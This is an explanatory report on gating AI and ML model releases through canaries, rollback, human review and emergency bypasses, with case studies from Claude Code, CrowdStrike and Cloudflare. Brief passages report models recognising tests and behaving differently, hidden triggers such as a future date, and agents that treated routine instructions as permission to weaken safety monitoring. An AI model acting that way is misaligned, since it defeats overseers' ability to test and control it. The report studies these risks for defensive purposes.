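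A canary can also include too few people from one group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety methods, notes that the rule of three also applies separately to subgroups such as age groups. Suppose speakers of one language send one request in 1,000. A canary with 3 million clean requests would include only about 3,000 of theirs, so their failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At full release, that rate would mean up to ten failures a day in this group.

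If the team starts the canary in one country or on one type of device, it will miss some groups completely. OpenAI's replays similarly left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. To cover such groups, a team can include more of their members in the canary and calculate a separate bound for each group.

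A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Adding test cases then measures its behaviour in tests more precisely, but not necessarily its behaviour in use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model classified almost 100% of traditional test conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. This suggests that replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that reveal a test.

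A canary has an advantage here because its requests come from real users. The team can preserve that advantage by giving the candidate the same instructions and tools it will have after full release, and no sign that it is in a trial. The canary still wouldn't reveal a behaviour whose trigger, such as a particular phrase or a future date, never occurs during the trial.

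## When does rollback work, and what can it not undo?

Rollback limits the harm from faults that the earlier gates missed, but only once a team has noticed the fault and switched versions. It can't reverse what the model has already done.

### Where the time goes

The harm from a faulty release is roughly

harm = extra failures per request × requests per day × days until recovery

Recovery time has three parts. *Detection* lasts from the release until someone notices the fault, *decision* from then until someone chooses to roll back, and *reversal* from then until the earlier version is serving users again.

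Suppose the card issuer's new fraud detector handles a million payments a day and misses a type of theft that the old one caught. It lets through one extra fraud in every 10,000 payments, or 100 a day. The pattern takes three weeks to show up in disputes, managers take a day to agree on a rollback, and engineers need four hours to carry it out.

| | Detection | Decision | Reversal | Extra frauds |
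|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 21 days | 1 day | 4 hours | 2,217 |
| Instant reversal | 21 days | 1 day | none | 2,200 |
| Faster detection | 7 days | 1 day | 4 hours | 817 |

Instant reversal would prevent less than 1% of the harm. It helps far more when a fault is obvious immediately. If the model started freezing every card, an alarm might sound within a minute and an engineer might decide to roll back within ten minutes. In that case, 96% of the harm would occur during the four-hour reversal.

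### Restoring more than the weights

A rollback has to restore the model's weights and the features, prompts and serving software that Alenezi lists with them. The issuer also has to restore its old threshold for holding a payment. A chatbot that looks up documents needs a search index built with the same encoding model that processes its queries, or it will retrieve the wrong passages.

Suppose version 7 of the fraud detector uses the number of payments in the past hour and holds any payment that scores above 0.9. Version 8 counts payments over 24 hours and holds anything above 0.8 because its scores run lower. When version 8 develops a fault, the engineers restore version 7's weights but leave version 8's 24-hour count and threshold in place. A customer who has made six payments since yesterday now gets the score that version 7 learnt for six payments in an hour, a pattern that often means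 a stolen card. The system also holds payments that score between 0.8 and 0.9, which version 7 would have let through with its original threshold.

If only the weights are rolled back, the registry shows an approved model in service, but nobody has tested the old weights with the new feature and threshold. This combination could easily do more harm than the original fault. Storing the weights, feature code and threshold as one numbered bundle prevents this, provided the old feature code still runs.

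A new version can also break the rollback mechanism itself. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose checking before each upgrade that rollback, fallback and emergency stops will still work afterwards. They tested staged upgrades on simulated robots, which are harder to roll back than a simple web service because they carry state from one moment to the next. Although the system was designed for rollback, it succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases in which a robot's behaviour drifted after an upgrade.

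### Three overlapping faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | Released | Reverted or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
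| Deletion of old reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The first change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default, and the company eventually restored it to high. Anthropic had known about the loss of quality before release, so most of the delay in reversing the change came from deciding that the trade-off was wrong.

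The second change was meant to make resuming a session after an hour's break cheaper by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made the system reprocess stored text, which Anthropic believes used up customers' allowances faster.

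This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

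The third change added a prompt instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company reverted the change immediately.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems. The model's weights had not changed, so restoring an older model would not have fixed them.

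Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and to limit changes meant for one model to that model. Any change that might reduce intelligence would get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release. The company also gave its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, because in a later test Claude Opus 4.7 found the caching bug with that context, while Opus 4.6 did not.

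These controls mostly shorten detection, the step that took longest with the caching bug. Session logs might have helped too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's outside audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it to editing without researching first. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that instructions to be brief remained after the April 20 revert. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the word limits that Anthropic removed, so both accounts could be true.

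### Rules that roll back automatically

A rule that automatically restores a specified version when a measurement crosses a set limit removes most of the time spent deciding whether to roll back. Sadeghian and colleagues, whose simulations showed how a canary can block good models, also designed a framework for choosing whether to retrain, alert a person or roll back when the data change.

Their framework retrains only if a detector has flagged a change, at least 70% of the labels for the new training data have arrived, and the current model has lost at least five percentage points of accuracy. If there is a flag but too few labels or too small a loss, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model goes through a canary, where any of these conditions triggers a rollback:

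- The new model's accuracy is lower than the old one's by more than a set margin.
- The incoming data look corrupted for several checks in a row, for example because a feature is stuck at one value.
- The new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer.

Sadeghian and colleagues rejected a rule that rolls back whenever the new and old models disagree too often, although it would avoid waiting for labels. If the pattern in the data reverses, a correct new model will disagree with the outdated one on nearly every case, so the rule would roll back the correct model.

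After a rollback, the framework temporarily blocks retraining. If corrupted data caused the rollback, the block normally lasts until the data have been clean for 200 records. If the new model was simply worse, the block is shorter and can end early if accuracy collapses.

No policy was best on all 13 data streams. When one retraining counted as one wrong prediction, a simpler policy of retraining either on a schedule or at every flag came first or tied for first on every stream. The framework reliably beat both of these policies, and a policy of never retraining, on only four streams, and only when one retraining counted as many more wrong predictions. On one of those streams, it had to count as between 41 and 1,013.

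Rollback did poorly on the stream designed to show its value, which contained subtly corrupted airline data. In 22 of 30 runs, the rules removed at least one model after the corruption began. The framework still scored about 8% lower than a policy that deployed a retrained model at every flag.

The framework's block, which depends on the cause, did better than a fixed block of 5,000 records in another experiment, where a real change followed soon after a period of corrupted data. In all 30 runs, the framework's block had ended by the time the change arrived, but the fixed block was still in force. Accuracy was 67% with the framework's block and 62% with the fixed one. The researchers built this data stream after their original test failed to trigger the difference, so the result shows that the design can help but not how often it would.

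The framework rolls models back only during the canary. Once it promotes a model, it has no rule for returning to the previous one. An issuer whose fraud labels arrive after three weeks would need rollback rules that still apply long after promotion.

### When the older model is worse

Rolling back may be the worse choice if the earlier model's performance has declined since it was approved. Suppose version 7 caught 80% of fraud in January but catches only 55% in June because fraudsters have changed their methods. Version 8 catches 70% but wrongly holds many payments from one country. If there are 1,000 frauds a day, rolling back to version 7 ends those holds but lets through 150 more frauds a day.

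How fast a model loses accuracy depends on the data. In simulations by Sadeghian and colleagues, a model that was never retrained was right about 17% of the time on one stream of insect-sensor data, compared with about 55% for a model retrained regularly. On a stream of weather data, the gap was less than one percentage point.

The issuer can check in advance whether version 7 still performs well by continuing to run it in shadow mode after promoting version 8. If both versions perform poorly, Alenezi suggests other fallbacks, such as fixed rules or a simpler model. The issuer could also send only the affected country's payments to version 7. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that in fields such as credit and healthcare, automatic rollback can silently restore a model whose known faults were the reason for retraining, so they recommend keeping a person involved.

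### Harm that outlasts the model

Restoring the old fraud detector doesn't recover the money lost to the 2,217 frauds or help a customer whose card was declined at a hospital. To compensate people, the issuer has to know which model version made each decision, so it needs to log the version with every payment.

Rollback is harder with agents because they act in other systems. If an agent has sent emails, issued refunds or deleted files, someone has to deal with each action separately, and some cannot be reversed. Anthropic's April 10 fix did not repair code that Claude Code had written during the previous 15 days. A commenter quoted by InfoQ said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but in an automated pipeline it can stay hidden until "3 tasks downstream". Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, which restored some of their allowance but could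 not recover the time they had lost.

A developer can't withdraw published model weights from people who have already downloaded them. It can release a corrected version and ask users to switch, but copies of the old one will keep working.

A faulty model can also contaminate the data used to train its successors. If customers never dispute some of the frauds the detector missed, the issuer will record those payments as legitimate. The next candidate will learn to classify similar fraud as legitimate, even if version 8 has been out of service for months.

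OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI eventually found that a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin". The pattern had also spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality.

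OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The data used to train GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress them. A less noticeable habit, such as overlooking one kind of security flaw, could pass between models in the same way.

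### Finding the fault among later versions

If the issuer releases a new fraud detector every day and takes three weeks to notice a fault, about 21 versions may contain it. Amazon's deployment template responds to a rejection by restoring the latest approved version, so it would replace today's faulty model with yesterday's, which may have the same fault. The issuer would have to identify the last good version and reject all the later ones, oldest first, so that no other faulty version goes live.

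Rolling back to a much older version also removes every improvement made since. Claude Code had this problem on a small scale. On April 1, rolling back to the product as it was on March 25 would have removed the caching bug but kept the lower reasoning effort. Undoing both would have required going back to before March 4. Releases were also frequent. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists ten versions in the ten days after the caching bug was fixed, the last of which removed the word limits.

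Instead of rolling back the whole release, engineers can remove only the faulty change, if they can find it. Anthropic (2026) reports that its engineers and AI agents merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. At the September rate, over 630,000 changes would accumulate in three weeks. A binary search, which tests the version halfway through and then repeats within the half that contains the fault, would find the faulty change in about 20 tests.

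Testing to find the faulty change works well for a crash, which either happens or doesn't. A 3% drop in quality is much harder to trace because any test result can be wrong. If each result is right 95% of the time, 20 independent results will all be right only about 36% of the time. Later changes may also depend on the faulty one, so removing it creates an untested combination, which should go through the gates like any other candidate.

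Teams can avoid much of this search by putting each change behind a *flag*, a setting that turns it off without a new release. The Claude Code team does this, according to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). Staff use a change first, the team then releases it gradually, and its author and an on-call engineer watch for problems. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If merged changes had exactly doubled and that share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would still have risen by 20%. The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and those that engineers fixed with a new change, as they did with the caching bug.

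## What does a human reviewer catch before release?

A person who signs off a candidate model may find a defect that the tests missed, decide whether the model is acceptable for its intended use, delay the release, and leave a record of who approved it. Experiments suggest that people are bad at finding defects when nearly everything they review is sound, as is usual at the end of a pipeline. There is a stronger case for having a person decide whether the model is acceptable.

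Suppose 2% of the card issuer's candidates still have a serious defect when they reach the reviewer. The table shows what happens to 1,000 candidates if the reviewer never blocks a good one.

| Share of defects found | Defective candidates stopped | Defective candidates released | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 6 | 98.6% |
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 99.8% |

A reviewer who catches 70% of defective candidates cuts the share released with a defect from 2% to 0.6%. One who catches 10% cuts it only to 1.8%. At half an hour per candidate, the first reviewer spends about 36 hours for each defect found, and the second spends 250.

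### Approval by an outside board

Many companies send important software changes to a *change advisory board*, a group outside the team that made the change. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority examined about a million changes at financial firms, according to sysdesign-wiki. It found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed and that some rejected none in 2019, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. The regulator questioned whether such boards are effective.

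A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the candidates in the example. A year without any rejections is stronger evidence, because a board that reviewed 500 such candidates and found 70% of the defects would have less than one chance in 1,000 of rejecting nothing.

The best-known evidence on boards comes from DORA, a software delivery research programme that is now part of Google Cloud. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people about their organisations, recruiting them through email lists and social media and asking them to pass the survey on. It sorted respondents into four performance groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, what share of changes caused failures, and how quickly they restored service.

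DORA's survey respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if their organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes, but more approvals were associated with larger, less frequent releases. An analysis of the 2014–2017 surveys, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, had also linked outside approval to slower delivery but not to the failure rate.

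These correlations don't show that boards are useless. Two of DORA's four measures concern delivery speed, so a board that delays releases can push a team towards the lowest group even if it prevents failures. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after failures, so the failures may have led to the boards. The survey can't show which came first because everyone answered at a single point in time. DORA's listed controls (industry, company size and experience) don't account for how risky each change was.

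Larger releases can also hide a board's benefit. Suppose a board finds 70% of defects, but the delay it adds leads the team to put three changes in each release instead of one. If 2% of changes are defective, the share of releases with a defect falls only from 2% to 1.8%, even though 70% fewer defects reach users.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management correlates strongly with better availability, while sending every change to a board does not. These findings fit the view that outside review helps only when organisations use it selectively, but they are also correlational.

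In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (Google, 2025), 95% of respondents relied on AI and 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote. Google Cloud (2025) reports that AI adoption was still associated with less stable delivery, and argues that more changes cause instability where testing and feedback are weak. Kodus' *DORA 2026*, a vendor's commentary on DORA's 2026 report, warns that faster coding may just move the bottleneck to review.

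DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change while automated tests check for faults. The development platform can log the colleague's approval, so a company doesn't need an approval board to separate duties or keep a record. DORA would keep boards for business decisions, such as whether an earlier launch is worth the risk.

Delaying a release helps only if the team learns something in the meantime, so three weeks spent waiting for a meeting would not help. Three weeks in shadow mode would give the card issuer time to receive disputes about payments that the candidate would have let through.

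### Why people miss rare defects

Airport screeners have a similar problem, because almost every bag is harmless. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

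*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would report one, a shift that averaged 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Professional experience did not significantly affect the shift. The true average may be smaller, since the largest effects tended to come from small studies.

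The shift was also larger when participants learnt after every image whether they were right, probably because this kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Model reviewers seldom get such fast feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate how difficult their task is. Reading a test report is also a different task from searching an image. But most low-prevalence experiments used rates between 2% and 5%, close to the 2% in the card issuer's example.

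### Agreeing with the test results

A reviewer who has seen that a candidate passed its automated tests may defer to that result, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

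| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI product was fictitious, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real tool misleads them. Still, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

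Telling reviewers to be careful may not be enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. It also cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Personal accountability seems more promising. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less.

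### Approving what AI agents do

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests.

Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, though they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated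 check. Even so, the test is closer to a software approval than any mammogram experiment is, and its result is close to the 10% find rate in the table above.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. To review a plan, they have to judge whether it matches what they want, which they are well placed to do. Some of those rejections may reflect a change of mind instead of a mistake in the plan, so the 39% does not measure how often users find mistakes.

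In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. About 61% of the changes received no review, and AI tools alone reviewed 59% of the rest. Humans reviewed only 16% of all the changes.

In projects that had both AI-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing the two kinds about as often (30% and 31%). But about 26% of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments ranged from brief replies such as "thanks" to detailed criticism, so even these figures overstate how much careful review took place.

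Developers say they are more cautious with AI-written changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted these changes less, and respondents were more likely to withhold approval if they still had doubts. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of respondents described making deeper checks, such as running the code themselves. Both surveys relied on self-reports. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code fell as output grew.

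### Can sign-off make a flawed system look safe?

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such oversight can do harm. People struggle to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and they often make the outcome worse when they override it. Requiring human oversight still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt systems they should have fixed or rejected. The requirement can also shift blame to frontline staff.

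One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. It allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, in sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Green argues that if the court doubted the scores, it should have kept them away from judges until they improved. Elsewhere in the United States, judges had often used their discretion to override such tools in harsher and racially biased ways.

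The main argument for keeping people involved is that some decisions depend on context and values. Green accepts much of this argument and notes that algorithms can't adapt to circumstances their rules don't cover. In the shadow test described earlier, the card issuer's candidate would have stopped 60 more frauds and delayed 190 more honest customers. Software can count both groups and apply a limit on delays, but someone has to decide what limit is fair to customers.

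Green's evidence concerns people who oversee individual decisions, such as a judge looking at one defendant's score. Approving a model for use is closer to Green's proposed alternative, *institutional oversight*, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to a reviewer who is supposed to spot defects in a long series of candidate models than to a considered decision about whether to use a model at all.

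### What a reviewer needs

Some expert testers felt uneasy about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and had noticed something that the measurements had not detected, but OpenAI released it anyway. To be useful, a reviewer needs evidence that the automated gates haven't already used and the authority to act on it.

For the card issuer, that evidence could include examples of the candidate's worst mistakes, results for each group of customers, and a list of what the tests did not cover. Given the mammogram results, the reviewer would probably benefit from writing down a judgement before seeing whether the candidate passed. The reviewer should also be able to reject the candidate, demand another test or restrict the release to certain payments. DORA warns that treating all changes equally leaves people with too little attention for the risky ones.

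Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether the people responsible for AI research understand it. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the team, who couldn't use AI to answer. If the team failed, releases that depended on the work would stop until the team had fixed the problem. If teams would fail on a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits.

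### Testing reviewers with planted defects

Airports already measure how well their screeners find threats. Software inserts fake guns and explosives into images of real bags, then tells screeners who spot one that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard need more training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

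The card issuer could do the same with *seeded defects*. It might send the reviewer a candidate whose test report omits one country, or whose training data include information not yet available at the time of a payment. The pipeline would refuse to deploy these candidates even if the reviewer approved them. If the reviewer caught 14 of 20, the estimated find rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow that interval to about 60% to 79%. The issuer also has to count the good candidates that each reviewer blocks.

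Planted defects may also help reviewers find real ones. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, and false alarms did not increase. For about half of the students, all 50 added trials contained a T, so they saw two planted targets for every real one. An issuer with 20 real defects per 1,000 candidates would have to plant 40 to match that ratio.

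In a second experiment, students looked for two different letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Planting only missing test results might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice leaked training data. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also raised false alarms. There is therefore a stronger case for using seeded defects to measure reviewers than to reduce what they miss. But seeded defects can't measure how well a reviewer judges acceptability, because there is no answer key for that.

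## How do emergency bypasses and exceptions weaken a gate?

A gate can only stop faults in changes that go through it. Every pipeline needs an emergency bypass, but each time someone uses it without causing trouble, the next use becomes easier to justify. A gate can lose most of its effect this way even if its rules stay the same.

### A fast route for emergencies

Suppose thieves find a weakness in the card issuer's fraud detector and get 500 fraudulent payments an hour through it. The normal tests, approval, shadow run and canary take three days, during which 36,000 fraudulent payments would go through. An engineer can write a rule that blocks the attack within an hour. Even if that rule had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly holding 20,000 honest payments, releasing it at once would do far less harm than waiting. Waiting might be better if the fix could freeze every card in the country.

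Engineers call this emergency permission *break-glass* access. A sound procedure limits it to a few people, such as on-call engineers, and to the system at fault. The procedure should also exclude automated agents by default, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

A second person has to agree before an emergency change goes live. That person can't study the change for long, but can ask whether a rollback would solve the problem. The pipeline should still run every check that takes only minutes, which usually includes a brief canary on a small share of traffic.

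The access should expire automatically, perhaps after four hours. The change also needs an end date, or a temporary patch will stay in the product without approval. But removing the rule automatically on that date could let the thieves back in, which is the same drawback as an approval time-out set to "cancel". The issuer could instead warn a named manager, who must either extend the rule once or remove it.

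When an emergency change skips gates, someone who did not make it should put it through those gates within a few days and check whether the emergency was real. After an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for businesses that had worked around the outage, including who had approved emergency changes to internet routing and whether anyone planned to undo them.

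### How a gate empties

Suppose the issuer's review initially stops 70% of defective candidates. The table shows how four changes that might each seem reasonable could reduce that share.

| Change | Defective candidates stopped |
|---|---|
| None: every candidate gets a full review | 70% |
| A fifth of candidates go live as exceptions | 56% |
| The team labels 30% of the rest "minor", which exempts them from review | 39% |
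| An easier test lowers the share of defects that reviews find from 70% to 50% | 28% |
| Reviewers approve half of the defective candidates they identify | 14% |

The figures depend on the assumption that defects are equally common in every group. Rushed changes probably have more defects, so the true decline could be larger.

Deadlines often make exceptions routine. If one team gets an exception to meet a launch date, other teams learn that a launch date is a good enough reason, and they plan their schedules expecting to get an exception too.

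Teams tend to lower pass marks just after a candidate has failed. Suppose a fraud detector must catch 17 of 20 known frauds and catches 16. The engineers look through the four misses, argue that one was mislabelled, and lower the pass mark to 16. They may be right about the label, but they would not have looked for errors if the candidate had passed. As in the earlier example, the lower mark more than doubles a bad candidate's chance of passing, and it also applies to every later candidate.

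When a gate compares each new version only with the one it replaces, performance can decline over time even if nobody changes the pass mark. If a fraud model's catch rate may drop by up to one percentage point per promotion, ten promotions can lower it from 80% to 70% without a failed test. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

Teams also avoid review by classifying changes according to file type instead of possible effects. Few people would call a new fraud model minor, but many would describe a new threshold or list of inputs that way. Reviewers have little reason to refuse a candidate if managers overturn most refusals, because each refusal then starts an argument and rarely stops a release.

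### The Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The designers had not expected gas to damage the rubber rings that sealed these joints. Engineers first found such damage in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. They analysed it, concluded that the joint still had enough safety margin, and accepted the risk. When later flights returned with more damage, the engineers judged it against the damage they had already accepted.

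Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people in an organisation gradually come to see as normal something they would once have treated as a warning. In her account, engineers and managers mostly followed their procedures, and formal reviews approved each flight. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last one all succeeded. By the rule of three, that record only rules out a failure rate above about 12%. Similarly, 30 exceptions without an incident only rule out an incident rate above about 10%, but whoever granted them may feel that experience has proved them safe.

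The comparison with the shuttle has limits. NASA's engineers examined and documented the damage, while a team that skips a gate may never learn what it would have found. Some people who bypass gates also know they are breaking a rule, which is not what Vaughan meant. The issuer can test whether a looser rule is safe because its fraud detector makes a million decisions a day, whereas the shuttle flew only a few times a year.

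Some gates are too strict, as in the simulations where a canary blocked many useful models, and relaxing them is an improvement. A team can guard against fooling itself by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a looser rule. Vaughan's study began with a disaster, so it can't show how many organisations have relaxed similar rules without harm.

### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. In its preliminary review of the July 2024 failure, CrowdStrike (2024) describes two release processes. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files called *Rapid Response Content*, which tell the program what new kinds of attack to look for, went through an automated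 validator and then to customers without a staged release.

The reason was speed. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that these files let it respond to new threats "at operational speed". The company also stressed that such content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver", as The Hacker News (2024) reported. This was true, but the program still had to read the data, and a bad file could crash it.

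On July 19, 2024, a CrowdStrike content file crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of content that defined 21 inputs, although the program supplied only 20. Earlier files of this type accepted any value for the last input, so the program never tried to read it. The July file required a particular value, so the program looked for a 21st input and read memory it should not have. The validator had passed the file because the validator also expected 21 inputs.

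CrowdStrike had relied on the validator, a stress test in March and four successful earlier releases. None of those releases had used the 21st input, so they provided no evidence about this fault. As with the shuttle, past success made a risky release look safer than it was.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to come back online. A canary covering 1% of the affected devices would have crashed about 85,000 of them and revealed the fault within minutes, because the failure was immediate and easy to detect.

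Within days, CrowdStrike (2024) promised to release each content update in stages, starting with a small canary group. By August 6, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), it had added the extra deployment stages and acceptance checks and improved its tests. It also gave customers more control over when they receive these updates. Customers who wait are safer from a faulty update but go longer without protection against new attacks.

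### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to identify bots, and a *feature file* lists the model's inputs. In November 2025 the company was generating a new file every five minutes and sending it across its whole network so the model could keep up with attackers.

On November 18, a change to database permissions caused the query that built the file to return duplicate entries. The file doubled in size and exceeded the software's limit of 200 features, according to Cloudflare's chief executive in the report quoted by Krebs on Security. The software crashed instead of keeping the previous file. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the five-minute updates alternated unpredictably between good and bad files. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

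The outage disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). Cloudflare already released its software in stages, with automatic rollback if measurements got worse. Configuration changes skipped this process because the company wanted them to take effect everywhere within seconds or minutes. The bot model's weights had not changed, so a gate that examined only new models would not have run.

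A second outage, on December 5, affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When an internal testing tool turned out to be incompatible with that change, engineers switched the tool off through the fast configuration system, which exposed an old bug and caused the outage. Although protecting customers was urgent, turning off the testing tool was not, so engineers could have used the staged route for it.

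Cloudflare then began a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which put configuration changes through the same kind of staged release as software. It also revised the emergency procedures, because security controls had delayed staff who needed access to repair tools. Cloudflare (2026) reports that one of the programme's own changes, which automated a manual step, caused an outage on February 20. In May, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the work was complete, including Snapstone, a new tool for safer configuration changes.

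### Developers that can revise their own thresholds

Some AI developers publish frameworks that set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds work as gates on training or release. Because the developer writes its own rules, it can change them when a model gets close to a threshold.

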